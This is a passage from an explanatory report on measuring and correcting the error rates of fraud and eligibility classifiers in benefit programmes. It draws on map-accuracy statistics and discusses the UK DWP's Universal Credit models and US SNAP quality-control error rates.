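| Claims | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Flags | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| User's accuracy of flags | 60% | 60% |
| Eligible claims flagged | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of eligible claims flagged | 11.9% | 3.5% |

An eligible person in the group is more than three times as likely to receive a wrong flag, because more of the group's claims are ineligible, about 16 per cent against 6. A caseworker who looks only at flagged files might see no difference between the two groups. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier generally cannot equalise both user's accuracy and the risk of a wrong flag for eligible people, so the agency should report both for every group.

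### The UK's model for Universal Credit advances

DWP has published more about errors by group than most agencies. Since May 2022 it has used a machine learning model on requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first regular one. The model scores each request for fraud risk and sends high-risk requests to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay.

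The department did not publish its first fairness analysis, from early 2024, but the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department itself published a second analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025.

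For each group, DWP calculated how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely a referral was to be correct, meaning that the caseworker refused the advance. The second measure is user's accuracy. DWP published both as ratios to a comparison group, so a ratio of 2 means twice as likely.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
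| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

(People aged 66 and over had a referral ratio of 49, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the requests.)

DWP regards a result as good when the two ratios move in the same direction. By that test it found a problem with claimants over 45 and with non-UK nationals, and said it would retrain the model. The figures for non-UK nationals resemble those of the invented group above. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as referrals of UK nationals, but the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, so they had roughly 2.3 times as many wrong referrals per request.

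The test is too lenient in the case of couples. DWP counted their result as good because both ratios are below 1. But the model referred couples nearly as often as single people, and a couple's referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct. If 20 per cent of single claimants' referrals were correct, only about 5 per cent of couples' referrals were. Relative to the comparison group, user's accuracy was lower for couples than for people aged 55 to 65, whose results DWP did see as a problem.

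DWP could analyse only age among the nine characteristics that UK equality law protects. It requires information from at least 70 per cent of people to analyse a characteristic, and too few of those the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. Removing a characteristic from the model does not remove the need for this analysis. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that DWP had satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The gap in referrals by nationality still existed, presumably because other information in a request is correlated with nationality.

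Claimants cannot work out from ratios how often the model is wrong. DWP appears to have the data to calculate this, because it does much of what map makers recommend. It sends caseworkers a random sample of low-risk requests as well as high-risk ones, without telling them the risk score or that a model made the referral. From this sample, DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraud than random selection.

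DWP describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group and DWP did not weight the results, the ratio could not exceed 2, because half of the comparison sample would be high-risk. DWP must therefore have either weighted the two halves or sampled both groups at the same rate.

The figure of 2.9 also allows a rough estimate of user's accuracy. DWP puts fraud and error on advances in 2024-25 at between nothing and £60 million, out of £0.8 billion paid, which is at most 7.5 per cent. If 7.5 per cent of requests were fraudulent, about 22 per cent of referrals would be correct and the rest would concern legitimate requests. This estimate treats a share of money as a share of requests, so the true figure could be somewhat higher, but it would be lower if fraud is rarer than 7.5 per cent.

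A wrong referral does fairly little harm to most people in this case. The median delay for legitimate requests that the model referred was one day, though the median doesn't show the longest waits, and claimants may also have to find extra evidence. The savings are small too. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The committee has since published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), on a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness.

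### The 2026 test on choosing claims to review

DWP is now trying AI on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which agents check existing Universal Credit claims. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence or risk losing their payments for a time, so a wrong flag harms a claimant more than it does in the advances model. Until now, simple rules have selected most of the claims. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing an AI model to select claims and that staff would still make all the decisions.

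The existing rules for selecting claims to review are a low standard for a classifier to beat. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that agents found something wrong in 20 per cent of the claims they reviewed in 2024-25, down from 32 per cent in 2022-23. The Department for Work and Pensions had expected 24 per cent. Agents carried out 924,000 reviews in 2024-25, so roughly 740,000 found nothing wrong. In the department's annual random sample, 24 per cent of claims were incorrect, so the rules seemed to do worse than choosing claims at random.

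DWP answers that the two figures are not comparable because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. The objection is fair, and map makers also require both sets of labels to use the same definition. In a separate equality analysis, DWP concluded that targeting finds about 12 percentage points more error than DWP would otherwise find. An outsider cannot reconcile that gain with the hit rates without knowing which claims DWP compared.

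The live test could settle the matter at little cost because Targeted Case Review already selects some claims at random. DWP could have the same agents review claims chosen by the model, by the rules and at random, using the same threshold for an error and without knowing how each claim was chosen. About 1,700 reviews for each method of selection would give a four in five chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 20 and 24 per cent. Reviewing the randomly chosen claims would also reveal errors that the model had missed. Because the hit rate is lower than in the running example, about 250 reviews per protected group would be enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. DWP could then check its explanation that some protected groups are over-represented in the reviews because their claims contain more errors. If that explanation is right, their hit rates should be at least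 as high as other people's.

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what share staff had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gives none of these figures and states that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. But agents who suspect fraud during a Targeted Case Review pass the claim to the counter-fraud team, so a model that chooses claims for review can still lead to an investigation. To count these investigations, DWP would have to record which claims the model chose.

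## Correcting the totals that a classifier produces

An agency that counts its classifier's flags can get the wrong total for ineligible claims. In the running example, the classifier flags 10,000 claims, but the estimate from the reviewed sample is about 6,900. Map makers could make the same mistake by counting the pixels labelled "forest", which a computer can do in seconds. Tyukavina and colleagues advise them to estimate areas from a reviewed sample instead.

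### Why the errors rarely cancel

A count of flags is correct only if the number of wrong flags happens to equal the number of missed claims. There is no reason to expect this, because the two kinds of error come from groups of very different sizes and an agency sets the threshold for a flag with other aims in mind. Tyukavina and colleagues give the example of a map that guides law enforcement to illegal deforestation. The map should be cautious so that officers do not travel to places where nothing happened, but a cautious map misses more deforestation, so its count will be too low. Similarly, the cautious classifier described earlier flagged only 4,370 claims when 6,900 were ineligible.

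The two class rates show how far off a count is:

corrected total = counted total × user's accuracy / producer's accuracy

Multiplying the number of flagged claims by user's accuracy gives the number flagged correctly, and dividing that by producer's accuracy scales it up to include the missed claims. In the running example, the corrected total is 10,000 × 0.60 / 0.87, or about 6,900.

High overall accuracy does little to ensure that a total is correct. Jiang, Raichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Tree crop mapping of South America reveals links to deforestation and conservation*, mapped crops such as coffee, cocoa and oil palm, which cover less than 1 per cent of the continent. Their map was 99.6 per cent accurate overall, but for tree crops its user's accuracy was 83 per cent and its producer's accuracy was 66 per cent, so the corrected area was 1.26 times the area counted from the map.

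### The corrected total and its interval

The agency starts with the 10,000 flagged claims, takes away the 4,000 that were wrongly flagged and adds the 900 that the classifier missed. The result is 6,900, so the count was 3,100 too high, or 45 per cent. Map makers call the method behind this the stratified estimator:

share of ineligible claims = Σ W × (ineligible claims found / claims reviewed)

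W is again each group's share of the caseload, so this is the weighted sum from the sampling stage, written as a share. Olofsson and colleagues recommend this estimator, which Card applied to maps in 1982.

Researchers at first called such figures "error-adjusted". Tyukavina and colleagues now discourage the term because it suggests that the map's values are part of the estimate, which uses only the reviewers' labels and the sizes of the groups. "Corrected total" can be misread the same way.

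The standard error of the total, from the formula used to plan the sample, is 590 claims, so the 95 per cent interval is about 5,740 to 8,060. The count of 10,000 is well above that interval. The evidence against a count is not always this clear. In a worked example by Olofsson and colleagues, a map shows 18,000 hectares of deforestation and the sample estimate is 21,158, plus or minus 6,158. The map's figure is inside that interval, so it could be right.

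The usual interval assumes that estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation with only three missed claims in the sample. For the passed group alone, it gives 900 plus or minus 1,015 missed claims, or between −115 and 1,915, although there must be at least the three that reviewers found. An exact interval avoids this problem. Its lower end is the error rate at which reviewers would have a 2.5 per cent chance of finding three or more missed claims in 300, and its upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5 per cent chance of finding three or fewer. These rates give the range of about 190 to 2,600 missed claims reported with the error table.

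The exact interval for correct flags is about 5,420 to 6,560. To combine the two intervals, the validator can take the distance from each estimate to its upper limit (560 and 1,700), square both, add them and take the square root. The result, about 1,790, is the distance from the estimated total of 6,900 to its upper limit. The same calculation for the lower limits gives an approximate interval of 5,980 to 8,690. A treasury that planned for a worst case of 8,060 would allow for too few ineligible claims. Even if both groups were at their upper limits, the total would be about 9,160, so the count of flags is almost certainly too high.

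### Difference and regression estimators

The stratified estimator works for yes-or-no labels. A more general method, the **difference estimator**, also works when the software predicts an amount or a probability:

total = sum of the classifier's values for all claims + weighted sum of (reference value − classifier's value) for the reviewed claims

If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the first term is 10,000. Each of the 120 wrong flags in the sample contributes −1 with a weight of 33.3, and each of the three missed claims contributes +1 with a weight of 300. The sum is again 10,000 − 4,000 + 900 = 6,900. The same method corrects dollar amounts. Suppose software predicts overpayments averaging $90 a claim, and its predictions are $25 too high on average in a simple random sample. The corrected total for 100,000 claims is $6.5 million instead of $9 million.

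*Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) gives the general form of the estimator and notes that it is unbiased however poor the predictions are. The classifier's total differs from the true total by the sum of the classifier's errors, and a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate of that sum.

Unbiased estimates can still be imprecise. Suppose an agency draws a simple random sample of 600 claims, which happens to contain 70 flagged claims instead of the expected 60. Reviewers find that 42 of the flagged claims and 5 of the 530 passed claims are ineligible.

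| Method | Estimated ineligible claims | Typical standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels only | 7,833 | 1,036 |
| Difference estimator | 6,167 | 896 |
| Regression estimator | 6,849 | 741 |

The labels alone give too high a figure because the sample has too many flagged claims, 11.7 per cent instead of 10. The difference estimator subtracts the whole excess of 1.7 percentage points. This is too much, because a flagged claim is not certain to be ineligible. The **regression estimator** subtracts only part of it:

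share = share found ineligible in the sample + slope × (flagged share of caseload − flagged share of sample)

The slope is the share of flagged claims that are ineligible minus the share of passed claims that are ineligible, which here is 60 per cent minus 1 per cent, or 0.59. With a yes-or-no classifier, correcting the total with this slope gives the same answer as weighting the flagged and passed groups to their known sizes.

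When fewer than about half of the flags are correct, the difference estimator can be less precise than an estimate that ignores the classifier. In the earlier caseload, where 2 per cent of claims are ineligible and 29 per cent of flags are correct, the difference estimator would have a standard error of 849 claims with a simple random sample of 600. The standard error would be 572 using the reviewers' labels alone and 499 using the regression estimator.

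Tyukavina and colleagues point out that the regression estimator has a small bias, which fades as the sample grows, whereas the difference estimator has none at any sample size. The gain in precision is often worth it. They cite a project that combined coarse maps of whole regions with sharper images of sampled blocks. It cut the standard error for tree cover loss in Peru from 9.1 to 5.1 per cent, and for wheat in the Pakistani province of Punjab from 9.0 to 3.6 per cent. (The federal rules for SNAP error rates use a regression formula of the same family.)

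### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have a different method, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. It uses sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. For an eligibility classifier, sensitivity is the producer's accuracy of the ineligible class, and specificity is the producer's accuracy of the eligible class.

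Flags are of two kinds, ineligible claims that the classifier caught and eligible claims that it wrongly flagged:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula that corrected for reviewers' mistakes also corrects for the classifier's. In the running example, sensitivity is 87.0 per cent and specificity is 95.7 per cent, so the corrected estimate is 0.057 / 0.827, or 6.9 per cent, the same as the stratified estimate.

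Using the vendor's figures instead of the reviews can give the wrong total, even if the vendor measured them honestly on other caseloads. If the vendor reports 95 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity, the formula gives 0.07 / 0.92, or 7.6 per cent, which is about 700 claims too many. The estimate depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. Lowering specificity from 97 to 96 per cent would cut the estimate by about 1,000 claims, whereas lowering sensitivity from 95 to 85 per cent would raise it by about 900.

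Small validation studies cause the same difficulty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the example of 225 pregnant women and girls in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3 per cent. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence to 2.4 per cent, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the estimate of specificity, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

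The formula can also give impossible answers. If the classifier flagged only 2 per cent of claims, the vendor's rates would imply that −1.1 per cent were ineligible. Edwards and colleagues treat such a result as a sign that the rates may not apply to the population being assessed, but the rates may also fail to apply when the result is plausible.

Using the correction only where cases are common limits the effect of errors in specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a model to find mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction only to reports that a first screening had picked out. About 78 per cent of those were real cases, so a small error in specificity had little effect. The corrected total still leaves out cases that the first screening missed.

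The Rogan-Gladen estimator has an advantage when the share of ineligible claims changes between reviews. Suppose the share falls from 6.9 to 2 per cent, while the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The classifier then flags 5,950 claims. If the agency applies the user's accuracy and rate of missed claims from last year's review, it will estimate about 4,510 ineligible claims. Rogan-Gladen gives the correct figure of 2,000. An agency could therefore use it for monthly totals between full reviews, provided that sensitivity and specificity are stable.

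### Borrowed error rates

A classifier's sensitivity and specificity can change without anyone noticing. The vendor's new version, described earlier, flags 7,800 claims in the same caseload, which still contains 6,900 ineligible claims. If the agency applies the old version's sensitivity and specificity to the new count, it will estimate about 4,240 ineligible claims and could wrongly report a 39 per cent fall.

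In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same kind of failure when one language model grades the answers of others. He measured graders by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, the model Mistral Large scored 0.09 when it graded one small model's answers and 0.38 when it graded another's. In one comparison, a correction that used the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In his simulations, such a correction could be worse than no correction.

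Map makers also borrow error rates. Jiang and colleagues measured errors in countries where tree crops cover more than 0.5 per cent of the land, and applied the resulting factor of 1.26 to countries where tree crops are rarer, because they had too little data there for a stable estimate. The factor may not hold in those countries, and a state that borrows error rates from its neighbours takes the same risk.

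### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave machine learning researchers a general recipe for combining many cheap predictions with a few careful labels. For a simple share, it is

share = average prediction for all cases − average of (prediction − reference label) in the sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the rectifier. In the running example, the classifier flags 10 per cent of claims, which is 3.1 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 6.9 per cent. They acknowledge that, for an average, their method is the difference estimator. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, sets the formulas side by side and traces the method to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a tuning factor, which makes it the regression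 estimator. In the running example, the best factor would be the slope of 0.59.

The main changes are that the method can now estimate more kinds of quantities, including medians and relationships between variables, and that software makes it easy to use. For example, an agency could estimate how much more often self-employed people's claims are ineligible after accounting for age and household size.

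Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on six datasets by counting the labels needed to establish a finding. Showing that part of the Amazon had lost forest took 21 labelled parcels of land with the method and 35 without the predictions. The method reduced the number of labels needed by about 60 per cent in a study of proteins but only 16 per cent in one of health insurance. Treating the predictions as true gave a wrong answer in every case.

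The standard formula assumes a simple random sample. An analyst who applied it to the 300 flagged and 300 passed claims without weights would get a rectifier of 19.5 points and conclude that −9.5 per cent of claims are ineligible. Researchers have since adapted the method to other sampling designs. Datta and Polson published a weighted version in 2025, and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes one for surveys. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) combines predictions with stratified samples. In its simulations, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value between 94 and 97 per cent of the time.

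The reviewed claims must also be separate from the training data. If the agency retrains its classifier on the 600 reviews and then uses them to measure its errors, the errors will look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that avoids this problem. Researchers divide the labelled cases into parts and, for each part in turn, train on the others and measure errors on that part. With ten parts, the method gave narrower confidence intervals for deforestation estimates than the labelled cases alone. The agency must also use the same version of the classifier throughout. Mozer warns that providers of language models often update them without notice, so the version that labelled the sample may differ from the one that labelled everything else.

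Remote sensing was an early use of the method. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) applied it to questions such as how conservation zones affect deforestation. In the best case, the map made the reference sample as informative as one 17 times larger. *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations* (2026) extends the theory to maps in which nearby places resemble each other.

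### Totals for groups

A correction can give the right total for the whole caseload but the wrong total for every group within it. In the group described earlier, the classifier flags 2,500 of 10,000 claims as ineligible. Of these flags, 1,500 are correct, and the classifier misses another 75 ineligible claims, so the true number of ineligible claims is 1,575.

| | The group | Everyone else | Total |
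|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |
| After subtracting 3.1 points from both | 2,190 | 4,710 | 6,900 |
| True number of ineligible claims | 1,575 | 5,325 | 6,900 |

The single correction gives the right total but makes the group appear to have 39 per cent more ineligible claims than it does. Mozer shows that reviewing more claims does not reduce this kind of bias, because the bias comes from averaging two different error rates. Correcting each group with its own reviews solves the problem. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) points out the same weakness in the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which it calls by its machine learning name, the "adjusted count".

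### Budgets and claims of savings

If each award in the running example is worth $3,000 a year, a budget based on the flags would show savings of $30 million from stopping all 10,000 payments. Ineligible claims cost $20.7 million, and correct flags account for $18 million of that. The other $12 million in the budget would come from eligible people. An agency should therefore use the corrected total to report how much it loses, and the number of correct flags to forecast how much it can lawfully save.

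Correcting the totals also makes progress harder to prove. If an agency draws a new sample each year and the standard error is about 590 both times, the standard error of the change is about 835. The estimate would have to fall by about 1,640 claims, or 24 per cent, before the agency could be confident that the true number had fallen. Without correction, switching to the new version of the software would immediately appear to cut the total by 22 per cent.

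### A correct total does not correct anyone's decision

The agency learns from the corrected total that it has wrongly flagged about 4,000 eligible people, but correcting the total leaves all of them flagged. This is the main limit of the comparison between maps and people.

Map makers can choose a version of the map whose pixel count equals the corrected total. Tyukavina and colleagues stress that such a map still contains errors, which cancel out in the total. An agency could do the same by raising the score needed for a flag until the classifier flagged 6,900 claims, the corrected total. It might then flag 5,200 of the ineligible claims and miss the other 1,700. The total would be correct only because the classifier also flagged 1,700 eligible claims, wrongly putting those claimants under suspicion.

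Balanced errors are often good enough for land statistics. A country reporting its deforestation needs the right total number of hectares, so one hectare wrongly counted as lost can make up for another that the map missed. Errors about people do not offset each other. A woman who loses her benefit because a loan from her brother was counted as income gains nothing when the agency overlooks somebody else's income. If only totals mattered, the agency could pay each flagged claimant 40 per cent of the award, which would keep spending on the group correct even though nobody in it received the amount they were due.

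The reviews identify 120 of the wrongly flagged people, whom the agency should clear at once, but not the other 3,880 or so. Checking the remaining 9,700 flagged claims would cost $1.94 million at the guessed price of $200 a review, compared with $120,000 for the whole sample. In Michigan, a few hundred random reviews could have shown early on that most of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong, but finding out which ones required going through the cases.

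If the method itself was unlawful, an agency can sometimes remedy wrong decisions without reviewing each case. Australia repaid debts based on averaged income, and did not first work out what each person had earned. Such a remedy lets some people who were overpaid keep the money. In the running example, cancelling every flag would clear 4,000 eligible people, but the agency would continue paying 6,000 ineligible claims.

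Maps have the same limit when officials use them to judge individual farms. Jiang and colleagues warn that forest maps used to support European import rules often label small coffee plots as forest, so ordinary work on a plot can look like deforestation. A better estimate of total forest area would not change the label on any farmer's plot.

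## How US food assistance measures its errors

Every month, each US state draws a random sample of cases from its SNAP records and recalculates what the households should have received. Federal staff check part of the state's sample, and a formula combines the two sets of findings into an official error rate. Map makers use much the same procedure. Under the 2025 tax and spending law, the error rate will determine how much of the cost of benefits each state pays.

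### Two samples and a federal check

*§ 275.11 Sampling*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the sampling rules. Each state must draw one sample of households that received benefits and another of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, recommends systematic samples, and states may not replace a difficult household with an easier one. A state with 60,000 or more households must select at least 2,400 paid cases a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to dispute the result on the basis of sample size. No state selected more than 1,405 in fiscal 2023 (the year to September 2023), so all the larger states had evidently agreed to this.

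The sampling rules leave out households under investigation for fraud and people who withdrew an application before the agency decided. If an AI tool's flags lead to fraud investigations, the flagged households drop out of the samples that could have shown whether the flags were right.

State reviewers interview the household again and gather independent evidence. A review takes about nine hours, according to Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, a Hamilton Project analysis from the Brookings Institution. A payment counts as an error if it differs from the correct amount by more than a set tolerance, which was $58 a month in fiscal 2026. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, points out in *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) that reviewers may work months later, with information the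 caseworker never had. The measured rate therefore includes some errors that even a perfect caseworker or classifier would have made with the same file.

Federal staff then re-review some of the completed cases. eCFR's *§ 275.3 Federal monitoring* sets a target for a large state of 400 paid cases and 160 denied or ended ones. If the state disagrees with a federal finding, it has 20 days to ask for a ruling from an arbitrator who took no part in the re-review. Federal staff work from the household's file and the state reviewer's records, so they can see the reviewer's finding and will probably miss some of the reviewer's mistakes.

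In fiscal 2023 the 50 states and Washington, DC, completed reviews of 45,467 paid cases among 22.2 million households, or about one household in 490. Federal staff re-reviewed about 17,000 of those cases.

### The regression formula

eCFR's *§ 275.23 Determination of State agency program performance* gives the formula for combining the two sets of findings:

y′ = y + b × (X − x)

Here y is the average overpayment per case that federal staff found in the subsample, x is the average the state found in the same cases, and X is the average the state found in its full sample. The slope b is how much the federal finding rises, on average, for each extra dollar in the state's finding.

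Suppose federal staff find an average overpayment of $14 in the subsample, where the state found $11. The state found $12 in its full sample, and the slope is 0.9. The corrected average overpayment is 14 + 0.9 × (12 − 11), or $14.90. If the average benefit is $200, the overpayment rate is 7.45 per cent. The state's own figure of $12 gives a rate of 6.0 per cent.

The formula starts from the federal average of $14, which is $3 more than the state found in the same cases. It then adds 90 cents because the cases in the subsample happened to contain smaller errors than the full sample, according to the state. This is the regression estimator again, with the state's findings in place of the classifier's labels and the federal findings as the reference labels.

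USDA calculates an underpayment rate the same way and adds it to the overpayment rate, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out. If the invented state's underpayments matched the national averages for fiscal 2023, its total would be 9.09 per cent officially and 7.53 per cent by its own count. Under the 2025 law, that difference would raise its share of benefit costs from 5 to 10 per cent.

USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) shows that Nevada reported an error rate of 5.40 per cent and received an official rate of 6.71 after correction. Minnesota's rate fell from 6.96 to 6.40, but the official rate was higher than the state's own in 46 of 53 states and territories. If state reviewers' mistakes were equally likely in both directions, about half of the corrections would have lowered the rate. State reviewers are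 judging their own agency's work, and USDA published no national rates for 2015 and 2016 after integrity reviews of the states' quality control systems.

### The penalty for unfinished reviews

Some reviews never finish, for example because a household refuses to cooperate. If a state completes less than 98 per cent of its required sample, USDA adds a penalty to both its overpayment rate and its underpayment rate:

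penalty = 2 × (1 − C) × S

C is the share of reviews completed and S is the standard error of the state's rate. Suppose the invented state completed 84 per cent of its reviews, about the national figure in fiscal 2023, and its rate had a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. The penalty would be 2 × 0.16 × 1.1, or 0.35 points, which would raise its overpayment rate from 7.45 to 7.80 per cent.

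This penalty may be much too small. If overpayments made up 15 per cent of benefits in the unfinished cases, the true rate would be 0.84 × 7.45 + 0.16 × 15, or 8.66 per cent. A gap of that size is plausible, since in unemployment insurance errors were nearly twice as common among claimants who did not answer the questionnaire. The penalty also shrinks as a state reviews more cases, because the standard error falls, even though the households it failed to review still differ just as much from the rest. A state could therefore lower its official rate by leaving suspicious cases unfinished.

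Only four states reached 98 per cent completion in fiscal 2023. Delaware completed 42 per cent, and USDA assigned it an error rate of 22.80 per cent instead of the 13.88 per cent it had reported.

### What the headline rate leaves out

The national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 per cent, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments, according to USDA (2026). The rate does not measure fraud. In fiscal 2023, agencies caused 57 per cent of the errors by value and households caused 42 per cent. Bauer and Schanzenbach add that a procedural mistake can make an eligible household's entire benefit count as an error.

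The error rate excludes wrongful denials because it covers only households that received benefits. In map accuracy terms, it measures commission errors for the class "eligible" but not omission errors.

USDA measures denials separately with the case and procedural error rate, which is the share of denials, suspensions and terminations with at least one fault. *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), a web table from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), gives an official national rate of 38.34 per cent for fiscal 2025, with state rates from 6.19 per cent in South Dakota to 75.23 per cent in Georgia. The newest figure, from the department's August update, is 36.38 per cent for October 2025 to March 2026. It is based on the states' own reviews, before any federal correction.

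These rates count a late or unclear notice as a fault even if the refusal was right, so they do not mean that more than a third of refused households were eligible. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* lists several overlapping faults behind the fiscal 2023 rate of 44.5 per cent. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17 per cent of cases, and the notice was inaccurate in about 18 per cent. The 17 per cent is the closest of these figures to a wrongful denial rate, but readers who see only the headline figure cannot tell whether a state is refusing eligible people or sending faulty notices.

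An error rate also does not show changes in the number of denials. If a state doubled its denials from 10,000 to 20,000 a month and 17 per cent were still wrong, the number of wrong denials would rise from 1,700 to 3,400 a month.

### From a confidence rule to fixed thresholds

States with high payment error rates already faced penalties before 2025, under a rule that is still in force and allows for sampling error. A state is liable only if there is a 95 per cent probability that its rate is above 105 per cent of the national rate, for at least the second year in a row. The 2025 law instead compares one year's point estimate (the single best figure from the sample) with fixed thresholds.

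| | Older rule | 2025 law |
|---|---|---|
| When a state pays | 95% probability of exceeding 105% of the national rate, two years running | Estimated rate of 6% or more |
| Amount | 10% of benefits × (error rate − 6%) | 5% of benefits from a rate of 6%, 10% from 8% and 15% from 10% |
| Pennsylvania, on fiscal 2023 figures | $39.5 million | About $558 million |

The first payments under the 2025 law are due in the fiscal year that starts in October 2027, and states can use either their 2025 or 2026 error rate. States with rates above about 13.3 per cent get a temporary delay, so a state at 14 per cent would temporarily owe nothing, while one at 13 per cent would owe 15 per cent of its benefit costs. The Pennsylvania figure ignores this delay. ABC News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026) reports that Missouri's rate of 8.7 per cent could cost it $150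 million a year. A rate just under 8 per cent would halve that cost.

Bauer and Schanzenbach argue that the thresholds are too close together for so small a sample. The average state's standard error is about 1.1 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4.4 points wide, while the middle brackets are 2 points wide. They treated each state's published rate for fiscal 2023 as its true rate and worked out how often a new sample would put the state in each bracket. Illinois, at 9.91 per cent, had a 51 per cent chance of owing 10 per cent of its benefits and a 46 per cent chance of owing 15 per cent, a difference of about $226 million. California's rate of 13.40 per cent was so close to the point where the delay applies that the state had a 52 per cent chance of owing nothing and a 47.5 per cent chance of owing 15 per cent, or about $1.7 billion. Under the older rule California owed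 nothing that year, because its rate was not far enough above the national one to rule out chance.

The published standard errors are rough. USDA reports a standard error of 0.90 points for Hawaii's official error rate, from 191 federal reviews, and 2.03 points for the state's own rate, from 560 reviews. Re-reviewing a third of the cases should not more than double the precision, so the 0.90 figure is probably too low.

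Bauer and Schanzenbach go too far when they conclude that changes in a state's rate reflect luck more than changes in administration. Between fiscal 2022 and 2023, North Carolina's rate fell from 19.07 to 9.72 per cent and South Carolina's rose from 9.19 to 22.57. Chance could not plausibly explain changes that large. Five states, including Idaho and Wisconsin, also stayed below 6 per cent every year from 2022 to 2025. Luck matters most for the many states near a threshold.

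USDA defends the law as a way to make states accountable. When it published the 2025 rates, Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called them further proof that "state accountability is severely lacking in SNAP". The argument has some merit, because states decided who qualified while the federal government paid the whole benefit, and the older rule cost states little. Its penalties for fiscal 2023 totalled $102 million across seven states, about 1 per cent of the value of that year's errors. Requiring statistical confidence also makes states with imprecise rates harder to penalise.

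A charge that rose gradually with the error rate would still hold states accountable and give them an incentive to reduce errors, without the jumps at 6, 8 and 10 per cent. Averaging three years of results would cut a standard error of 1.1 percentage points to about 0.6. States could also review more cases. If state and federal findings had a correlation of 0.9, raising the state sample from 1,000 to 2,400 cases would cut the standard error from 1.1 to about 0.9 points, even with only 400 federal re-reviews.

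Bauer and Schanzenbach want Congress to repeal the cost sharing, and argue that neither a delay nor a switch to confidence intervals would be enough. A Senate committee has approved a farm bill that would delay the cost sharing.

### What the rule rewards

States have a strong reason to buy software like MiCARA, but some uses of it that lower the payment error rate harm eligible people. If all 100,000 claims in the running example are in payment and worth the same amount, and the 6,900 ineligible ones are the only errors, the payment error rate is 6.9 per cent and the state must pay for 5 per cent of its benefits.

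| What the agency does with the 10,000 flagged claims | Payment error rate | Eligible people cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9% | 0 |
| Checks each one and stops the 6,000 ineligible claims | 0.96% | 0 |
| Stops all of them without checking | 1.0% | 4,000 |

Checking the flags would cost about $2 million, if we guess $200 a review, and would lower the state's payment error rate by only 0.04 percentage points. The 4,000 wrong decisions would raise its case and procedural error rate, but no state pays a share of benefits because of that rate.

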